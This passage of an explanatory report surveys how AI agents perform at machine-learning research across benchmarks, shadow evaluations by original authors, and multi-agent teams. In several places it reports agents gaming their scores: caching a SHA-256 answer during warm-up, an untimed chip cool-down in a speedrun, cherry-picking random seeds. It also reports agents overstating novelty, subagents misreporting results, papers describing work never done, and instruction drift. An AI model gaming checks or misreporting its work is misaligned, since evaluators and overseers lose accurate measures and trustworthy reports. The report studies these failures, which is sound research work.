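| Evolutionary search, or further training of the model on its own experimental results | Scores held steady or rose in the settings the agent could see, and fell in the hidden one |
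| Freedom to divide a computing budget between small and large experiments | Scores generally fell; only GPT-5.4 improved |
| Web search, derivations from the papers behind the human methods, or background theory | Modest gains, which ordinary refinement easily matched |

The experiment with a flexible compute budget is the closest to how people develop language models. Because full-size runs are expensive, researchers usually try an idea on small models first and have to judge whether an improvement will hold at a larger scale. In the standard version of the task, an agent could train a 345-million-parameter model three times. In the flexible version, it could divide the compute for two of those runs as it liked, using models as small as 51 million parameters. That is enough for about 13 runs of the smallest model, with the same amount of text per run. Opus 4.6 used its budget aggressively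 and did worse than in the standard version, while GPT-5.4 used little of its budget and did better.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the judgment to choose informative experiments and to decide what the results supported, which is a weakness in experimental taste. These models all date from early 2026 or earlier, and later ones did much better on TasteVal, so a current model might make better use of the same freedom. The evolutionary search failed for a different reason. A search that keeps whatever scores best will overfit to the settings it is scored on, however capable the model, unless those settings are varied enough to rule out narrow tricks.

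MLS-Bench also sets a demanding human standard. The best method for a component may have come from years of competition between teams, whereas an agent in the main experiment had three tests. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can improve on the best work in a field, which most researchers don't manage in any given attempt either.

### Adaptation and invention

Benchmark scores don't show whether a successful method was new. When experts read the submissions to MLS-Bench, they found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as original. New components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why those components should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but tended to overstate their novelty, while Opus 4.6 tended toward careful tuning.

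In *Beyond Final Scores*, researchers from the Chinese company Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences counted how often agents produced something new. They ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours, such as speeding up GPU programs or training a small model. They kept each model's best solution to each task, which left 252. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories, and the researchers checked every solution it labeled as new.

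The largest category was the 111 solutions that added several known techniques to a standard approach. Only three solutions counted as new approaches, and none came from the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One of the three came from Kimi K2.7 Code, which had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how things were moving, shifted the image accordingly, and corrected the remaining errors. Each step was familiar, and video compression has long worked in much the same way, but the researchers judged that the standard approaches to this task did not suggest the combination.

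The true number of inventions could be somewhat higher. The researchers could reject a solution that Opus 4.8 had wrongly labeled as new, but they did not look for new solutions that it had missed. Keeping only the best of three attempts also removed any original idea that worked slightly less well than a conventional one. Rewarding the agents only for their scores gave them little incentive to risk an unfamiliar approach.

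Another 16 solutions exploited a weakness in the scoring, and GPT-5.5 wrote half of them. Such exploits can look like progress. In a separate experiment in the same study, in which agents reused lessons from earlier tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its score by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 without making the calculation faster. An evaluator who pushes agents to be more original but rewards only the score may get more of these shortcuts.

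Few human papers would count as inventions by such strict standards. None of these studies applied its labels to a sample of published ML papers, so there is no human rate to compare with 3 in 252. But SDPO combines distillation and reinforcement learning, which both existed long before it, and Jaffe and Sherburn might well have classed it as composed or modified. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, also relied heavily on existing parts, including attention and residual connections. Whether a method's parts are new doesn't determine how useful it is, and a new combination of existing parts can change a whole field.

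That models rarely invent new methods is therefore weak evidence that they are worse researchers than people. Their shortfalls on InnovationEval and MLS-Bench are better evidence, because those tests measure how large and general an improvement is, regardless of where the idea came from.

### The contrast with mathematics

AI has recently found many new results in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Earlier that year, another internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old geometry conjecture by finding a better arrangement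 of points than the one he had believed to be essentially the best.

Some of the contrast with ML comes from how people count results. The reports from mathematics emphasize successes, while MLS-Bench averages successes and failures together. The model made progress on about 9% of the mathematics problems. InnovationEval gave two agents a single problem, and if agents did equally well on ML problems, both would fail at least 80% of the time. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a post about the Erdős result on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, similarly notes that OpenAI may have searched through many open problems before solving one. A mathematician later got a publicly available model to reproduce the result. The proof is still correct, but a single success doesn't show how often the model would succeed on a problem that someone needed to solve.

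The form of the problems may help explain the difference. An open conjecture is usually precise enough that a proof or a counterexample settles it, whereas a request for a better training technique has no natural end point. Problem selection can't explain the difference, because people chose the problems in both fields.

A correct proof also needs no further evidence. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, but a reader can find such an error by going through the argument. In ML, a higher score may be due to luck, depend on one dataset, or disappear in a larger model, and finding out takes more experiments, sometimes at full scale. Lyu and colleagues call this problem "scalable discovery under unscalable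 verification".

The remaining difference is how much time and compute a trial takes. A model can often test a step in a proof by working through it, but to test a training method it has to train something. One ML task whose trials need little of either shows how much this might matter. The research group Fulcrum describes it in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR Speedrun and Specification Gaming* (2026). The goal is to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, as fast as possible on one chip. The record was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, the same model that achieved nothing on InnovationEval, cut it to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement.

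Fable 5 beat the best human result by training first on images shrunk from 32 to 24 pixels a side, then on larger ones, and finally at full size. People had long used this technique on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but it was absent from the published CIFAR records. This is a familiar kind of adaptation. Fable 5 also tried to cheat on the timing, for example by letting the chip cool for 60 untimed seconds before each run. Its measured improvement was 22.0% before Fulcrum removed such tricks.

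The speedrun is one favorable case, and METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to optimization problems are biased toward successes. Trials that took little compute were not enough for every model to succeed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same budget but did not improve on the record. Both considered starting training on smaller images, but neither tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed the technique as an idea, then dismissed it on the incorrect grounds that an existing solution already used it.

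## Six-day research projects judged by the authors of the original studies

Agents on InnovationEval, MLS-Bench and the CIFAR speedrun knew which score they had to improve, but many research questions come without a score. Someone who asks whether a chatbot's personality consists of separate, adjustable traits must first decide what would count as evidence, and no program can grade the answer. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues introduced shadow evaluation, a way to test agents on such questions. An agent gets the central question of a finished but unpublished study, investigates the question for several days and writes a paper. The study's authors then review the paper as they would a conference submission.

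Because the study is unpublished, the agent can't have memorized the answer and can't find it online. Evaluators can also repeat the exercise with each new model, as long as they keep finding researchers with unpublished work.

### Blind peer review as a test

Developers had previously tested AI systems on open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. The best-known example is the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system proposes ideas within a given field, drops those too close to published work, runs experiments and writes a paper. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which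 ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored below the threshold.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The workshop had also asked for interesting negative results, and the successful paper reported one. People did not edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The experiment therefore shows that the system could produce a paper of workshop quality, but not how often it would do so without people selecting its outputs.

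Selection is a general problem with this kind of test because developers can easily generate many papers. If each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Yamada and colleagues disclosed all their submissions, but another developer could report only the accepted papers.

Decisions also depend heavily on who reviews a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest ML conferences, sent the same submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers don't have to check every line, and some errors don't show in the text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study of 936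 papers by AI agents in which running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text.

AI reviewers are cheaper than people but can be more lenient. On 2025 papers, the AI Scientist's automated reviewer matched ICLR's decisions 66% of the time, giving equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, and human reviewers at NeurIPS agreed with each other at the same rate. But it approved 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%, so approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence that a paper is good. Zhang and colleagues add that a reviewer's accuracy in judging one property, such as clarity, doesn't carry over to others.

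Reviewers in a shadow evaluation have spent months on the same question, so they are hard to impress with a plausible summary. The drawback is that the review isn't blind, since they know that an AI wrote the paper.

### The two projects

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question, from a team including David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris at the UK AI Security Institute, concerned the personas of language models, which are stable patterns in how a model behaves. The agent had to find out whether one can measure and control personas as positions in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights (its internal parameters). It also had to test whether the traits were independent and whether they affected some behavior the agent had not trained for.

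The other question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors, concerned models such as TabPFN, which fill in a missing column of a table, for example whether a patient has a disease. Given a set of labeled rows, these models predict the labels of new rows without further training. If the new rows come from a different population, which is called distribution shift, the predictions can get worse without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this decline from unlabeled rows and ignores harmless changes in the data. The design also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

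The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped to set the computing budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had a Linux computer, web access, GPU credits and $3,000 for its own use of the model, and could check its remaining time and money at any time. It could hand work to subagents, which are further copies of the model, and have AI reviewers assess its drafts. The reviewers were three outside tools and a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form.

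People intervened three times. They patched a bug that crashed the scaffold, though the agent still lost some of its working memory at each crash, which happened five times in the personas project and 14 times in the tabular one. They extended the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours, because both agents had submitted papers that their own reviewer rated "weak reject" and had listed what they would do with more time. Finally, they asked the agents to rewrite the papers because they were almost unreadable.

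The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### How the tabular project ended in a negative result

The agent in the tabular project started with its most ambitious idea, an alarm based on signals from inside the model, such as how much attention the model gave each labeled row. It tested its ideas on real tables, but with data shifts it had created artificially. Within 14 hours it had tried and dropped six approaches. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but it never looked for a seventh. Instead, it changed its goal to writing a paper arguing that an alarm of this kind could not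 work.

The agent then carried out this weaker plan fairly carefully. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When it repeated the experiments on another tabular model, the results seemed to overturn the negative result until it checked the statistics and found an error. It revised its draft through ten rounds of AI review, each of which ended in a weak reject. It declared the work finished with three and a half hours left, got its extra day, and submitted a final version that its own reviewer still rated a weak reject. It had spent $1,235 of its $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, while the agent in the personas project spent $1,130.

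Nguyen agreed that, in his own experience, these signals don't work. But he objected to the conclusion, because a few failed signals do not show that every other signal would fail too. He called the reasoning a "proof by example".

The paper also proposed an alarm based only on the confidence of the model's predictions. It beat two published detectors on artificial shifts, which Nguyen considered the paper's only respectable result. But its score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 on artificial shifts to 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen also thought the method was either identical to one earlier technique or part of another. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the agent wrote its own version of one rival detector even though the original code was public.

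### Engineering, early ideas and honesty

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, managed rented chips, retrieved reviews by email and produced complete papers. They solved every technical problem they met except the bug in OpenClaw. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which a similar agent built and published an iPhone app, a much clearer goal than writing a good paper.

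Both reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Other researchers had shown that training a model on narrow examples of harmful behavior can make it behave badly in general. In the personas project, the agent found that a model could pick up the style of such examples without the harmful behavior, a finding that interested Africa.

Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not exaggerate their results. They dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. That instruction may have mattered a great deal. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, pursuing unpublished ideas from scientists at US national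 laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. None of the papers met all the conditions the scientists had set.

### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five reasons why the projects failed. One was poor judgment of what a good paper requires. In the personas project, the agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary, so a model could score well by copying words even if its personality had not changed. The agent's paper cited 16 works, while the original paper cited 52.

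The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked traits and the general claim drawn from a few failed signals. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, where a researcher might have designed a stronger experiment or asked the question differently. Africa remarked in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

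Part of the agents' difficulty was deciding which criticism to act on. The AI reviews listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a May 2026 study, concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

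If models can recognize poor research before they can produce good research, developers could use their reviews as a reward in training. The two projects can't show whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Developers would need to test the same reviewers on good papers too.

The third failure was in backtracking, which means abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier point to try another. The agents did this on a small scale, by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but never for a project as a whole. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods. After five hours, the first method had given some basic positive results, and the agent ignored the other two. It could have given the question to a fresh subagent with no record of the failed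 attempts. Both agents used subagents routinely, but rarely for this purpose.

Both agents also managed their resources badly. They had instructions to use up their budgets but spent less than half of the money for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours early, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models' estimates of how much can be done in an hour come from human writing, and don't account for an agent's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. According to the PostTrainBench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 also stopped early and needed a prompt to continue each time. The other failures may also explain some of the unspent money, since an agent with no new approach to test has little to spend it on.

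The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore. They were supposed to wait 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive the rule by judging that they had explored enough. Long projects make drift more likely because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary, which may leave out a rule from the first day.

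### Predictions and a second model

Before the experiments, twelve coauthors of the study predicted how the agents would do. They knew the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, though individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven expected a lack of creativity and judgment to be the main cause if the agents failed, and ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not.

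The coauthors, who study agents professionally, mostly anticipated the failures in judgment but were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Of the eleven who answered the question about specific problems, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, and seven expected it to report results selectively, but neither happened.

To check whether the failures came from OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, the team repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions and ended with a negative result and no new contribution. But it found a real dataset with a natural shift, a clear improvement on the earlier run. The original authors did not score the paper, so the comparison is based only on the team's own reading.

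GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. Nearly 100 hours of its time went unused. The new setup probably explains some of the difference, because it restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever the agent stopped early, but it did not make the agent spend its budget well.

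### Other explanations for the rejections

Africa and Nguyen may have judged the agents by how closely they followed the original studies. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", a comment he would have left out of a real review. The reviewers were also coauthors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team had worked on the original tabular paper. But many of their objections, such as that a conclusion didn't follow from the evidence, don't depend on a preferred approach. The AI reviewers, which had no study of their own to defend, raised many of the same points. Outsiders can check the personas paper and its logs, which are public. The team held back the agent's paper and logs from the tabular project because the original paper had not yet come out.

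The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In its publication, AI as Normal Technology, the team acknowledges that this could have influenced the research and proposes including people who disagree in future evaluations. These views are very unlikely to have produced the scores, but they could more easily have influenced the choice of papers and the interpretation of the logs.

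No person attempted either question under the same limits. The original authors spent far longer and used much more computing, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced a weak paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they gave the agents only one question from each paper, and that the agents left resources unused. A shortage of time or money therefore probably doesn't explain the weak papers, but this doesn't show how much better a human researcher would have done. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report after three days that the question needed a different approach, as a person might have. This requirement may have made the agent in the tabular project more likely to reach its negative result.

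The scaffold is harder to rule out. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, quotes Cong Lu, one of the creators of the AI Scientist, who thought that the agents had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would easily solve some of the problems. This is plausible for page limits and budgets, and a stricter scaffold could also force an agent to compare several approaches before choosing one. The team had tried to encourage exploration after seeing the same weakness in pilot runs, with little success. It also had Claude Fable 5 redesign the scaffold, but the model's sweeping changes, based on a single example, did not fix the main problems.

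Whether a better scaffold would help depends partly on what went wrong, which the coauthors disagree about. Some blame a lack of creativity. Others think the agents reasoned badly or suffered from epistemic lock-in, meaning they settled on a conclusion early and then couldn't make good use of evidence against it. The scores give some support to the second group, because the personas paper scored highest on originality and the early hypotheses impressed both reviewers. But the agents had good ideas only at the start, when the literature was most helpful. To separate the two explanations, evaluators could give the failed results to a fresh agent that hadn't worked on the earlier plan and ask it for a new approach. Good proposals would mean the original agent was probably locked in, and proposals as narrow as before would mean the model lacked ideas.

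A comparison with TasteVal also suggests that the agent's weakness was judgment. Opus 4.8 did about as well as the best human experts on TasteVal but earned 1 and 2 out of 6 in the shadow evaluations. In TasteVal, the model can see from its score whether an experiment has helped and when an approach has stopped working. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide both for itself, and it handled those decisions worst. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the projects also differed from TasteVal in other ways, such as requiring a paper.

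### Other projects and newer models

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Both were also ambitious studies aimed at a leading conference, and agents might do better on more routine questions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) argues that AI can already automate much of ordinary theoretical research, although its authors had not reviewed enough of their agents' output to know how much was correct.

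The study of 936 agent papers found results closer to those of the shadow evaluations. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' papers were rated higher for rigor and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Because the comparison was blind, prejudice against AI is a less likely explanation for the lower ratings, but at least some of the ratings came from language models, which are unreliable judges of novelty.

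Shadow evaluation does not test problem selection, because people give the agent its question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chooses its own question within a broad area and carries the project through to a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the system's five papers as favorable or borderline for a workshop, below main-conference standard, and low in novelty. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions, so even the workshop rating may be too generous.

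Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They had been unable to test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Stronger models have since come out, including Opus 5.5, which did better than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal. The pilot runs also give some reason to expect progress, since Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers with its reasoning turned off, although it made the same five mistakes with and without reasoning.

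## Coordination in teams of agents and people

The agents in the shadow evaluations could hand work to subagents, but one agent was in charge of each project. Much ML research involves several people who share code, data and chips. Suppose five researchers want to improve a model's Zulu. They have to divide the possible causes of its weak Zulu among themselves, and anyone who finds that a popular filter makes Zulu worse has to tell the others before they each spend a day testing it. If two of them interpret the same result differently, they need a way to settle the disagreement. They may also have enough chips for only two of the five experiments they want to run this week.

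A benchmark that tests one agent can't show how well a model coordinates, because the agent has nobody to inform, disagree with or compete with for chips. A team's high score isn't enough evidence of coordination either, since ten agents use far more computing than one. A fair comparison gives the same total computing budget to a team and to agents working separately. If the team still beats the best of the separate agents, the difference must come from working together.

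### When teams do better than separate agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. In financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, teams with a coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for single agents. In a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents scored 57%, while teams whose agents could not communicate scored 17%.

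On average across all the benchmarks, teams did about as well as single agents. The best-supported pattern was that adding agents tended not to help once a single agent scored above about 45%. The models were no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results may not hold for later ones. Each trial also used only about 4,800 reasoning tokens, shared by the whole team, so messages took up many of those tokens.

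In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 tasks that included ML, GPU programming and formal mathematics. Each agent had 12 hours. The researchers divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. Members of a team shared a forum and had no manager. The best team beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its score was 27% higher on average. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested such a team.

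A simple model explains why medium-sized teams win. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $a_N$ is how many standard deviations above average the best of $N$ attempts typically lands. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. For a task on classifying the nodes of a network, this gives:

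| | Average | Standard deviation | Attempts | Predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 81.7 |
| Teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92.1 |

The teams' higher average matters more than the extra chances separate agents get at a lucky result. The measured advantage was 17%, compared with a predicted 13%. A team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it would need a much higher average to compete, but on all four tasks the average fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

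The best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on this task, about ten points below the average team of ten, so sharing helped. Agents posted what they had tried and tagged the reports with words such as WIN and FAIL, so negative results spread as well as good ones. They also copied each other quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team but makes a large one converge on a single approach, and Wang and colleagues cite studies of human groups that found the same trade-off. The evidence on large teams is limited because each team size had only one to five runs and the forum's index showed the largest teams only the newest and unread posts.

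Teams did worse when a manager replaced the forum. On three tasks, teams in which one agent assigned all the work did worse than separate agents, because workers had to wait for the manager and never heard from each other. The coordinator in the financial tasks had been more useful, probably because that work can be divided cleanly in advance, whereas in research one person's result often changes what everyone else should do next.

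### Coding agents that have to cooperate

An agent on one of these teams could ignore its teammates and still produce a good solution. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose work had to fit together. It gave two agents different features to add to the same software, usually in overlapping parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other, and a program merged and tested their changes. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Both models date from 2025, so these figures may be out of date.

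In a smaller experiment, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Each agent adds another feature that has to work, which accounts for some of the drop. If every feature worked 83% of the time regardless of the others, two would both work 69% of the time and four would all work 47%. The rest of the drop suggests coordination got harder.

The problem persists in a newer model. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests. Some pairs called for conflicting changes to the same code, though a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. Others only required the two agents to agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary.

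| How the agents worked | Success on conflicting changes | Success on shared interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages and knowing both requests | 56% | 83% |
| One after the other | 54% | 77% |

The best messaging setup reached 32% and 77%. Giving each agent the other's request and asking them to solve both closed most of the gap. The agents could have sent each other those requests, so they weren't using the channel well. They usually wrote about the right things but often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out.

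Having the agents work in turn was nearly as good as using one agent and cost little more, but it would be slow in a large group. Unexpectedly, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work more often when it could see the history of edits, apparently because it took those edits for failed attempts at its own task.

Several groups have tried to classify such failures. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to agents that knew their partner's plan but didn't take it into account, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication. A 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, summarized in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), drew on more than 1,600 records and identified 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough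 to fix all of these, which needs to be tested again on current models. A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often successful teams make the same mistakes.

In both coding benchmarks, two agents working together did worse than one agent working alone. Neither benchmark had pairs of people attempt the same tasks, and two programmers who have never met and can't see each other's code may also do worse than one programmer alone.

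### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two studies published by Anthropic come closer to research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The task stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, a total of 800 agent-hours.

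In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce each of ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Human researchers with experience of these faults proposed methods for seven of them. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

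The two studies organized the work in similar ways:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people set | The problem, data and metric, plus broad directions for one team | The faults, benchmarks and rules |
| What agents chose | Hypotheses, experiments and methods | Methods and training data |
| How agents shared findings | A forum and a store of code | A forum with code, a leaderboard and a survey of the literature |
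| Effect of different starting points | Faster progress and a higher final score | No improvement |

People did more in the April study than propose research directions, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes as their only meaningful role. They also chose a problem with a clear score and built the tests. The agents still found ways to cheat, such as trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. The agents' best method worked on two other datasets, but another of their top methods brought no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

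Neither study gives strong evidence about the value of sharing. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in the sycophancy experiment, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. That was a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points. Wen and colleagues found during development that agents did best when the system copied all findings into each agent's workspace, where the agent could come across results it would not have known to search for.

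On variety, the studies seem to disagree. In April, agents that chose their own directions soon crowded into a few approaches, while agents with assigned directions stayed spread out and did better. In August, Chen and colleagues compared teams with no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, with seven runs of each. They measured variety by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of recent methods that belong to family $i$. With eight families, $H$ runs from 0 bits, when every method belongs to one family, to 3 bits when all are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4.

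The August experiment therefore tested initial variety, which soon disappeared, while the April agents stayed spread out. Lasting variety may be what helps, but the April result comes from only one team of each kind. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The two runs with this rule matched or beat ordinary runs on the target score. But in separate audits of behavior, one of the resulting methods did much better than its ordinary counterpart and the other did worse.

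### Copies of one model

A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. The copies have the same training, can read everything the others write, and don't get tired or compete for credit. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of them could, in principle, do months of human research in hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of the April project at $22 per agent-hour.

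The experiments support some of this. Forums spread results quickly, and agents leave a record of failed experiments, which people rarely publish. But shared training gives a copy no information about what another copy is doing now, and the pairs in the coding tests misjudged each other's work even though they ran on the same model. An agent that never tires also doesn't necessarily keep making progress. On the network task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. And if a team of 100 does worse than one of 64, a team of thousands would need a better way to organize itself.

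The main argument against relying on copies is that they share blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the errors of $n$ judges have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging their opinions is only as good as averaging

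$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 copies are worth about two independent judges. With 0.1, they are worth about nine. These correlations are only illustrations, and neither Anthropic study measured the real one. Human researchers also share biases, as the paper acknowledges, so the comparison depends on whose errors are more alike.

Shared blind spots do less harm when a program can score the results, because only one copy has to find a good method and scoring identifies the bad ones. The copies might still all overlook the same promising approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, perhaps because it was the best available or because the agents rarely considered others. In open-ended research, copies would also have to judge each other's conclusions, and an error they all shared could pass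 every review.

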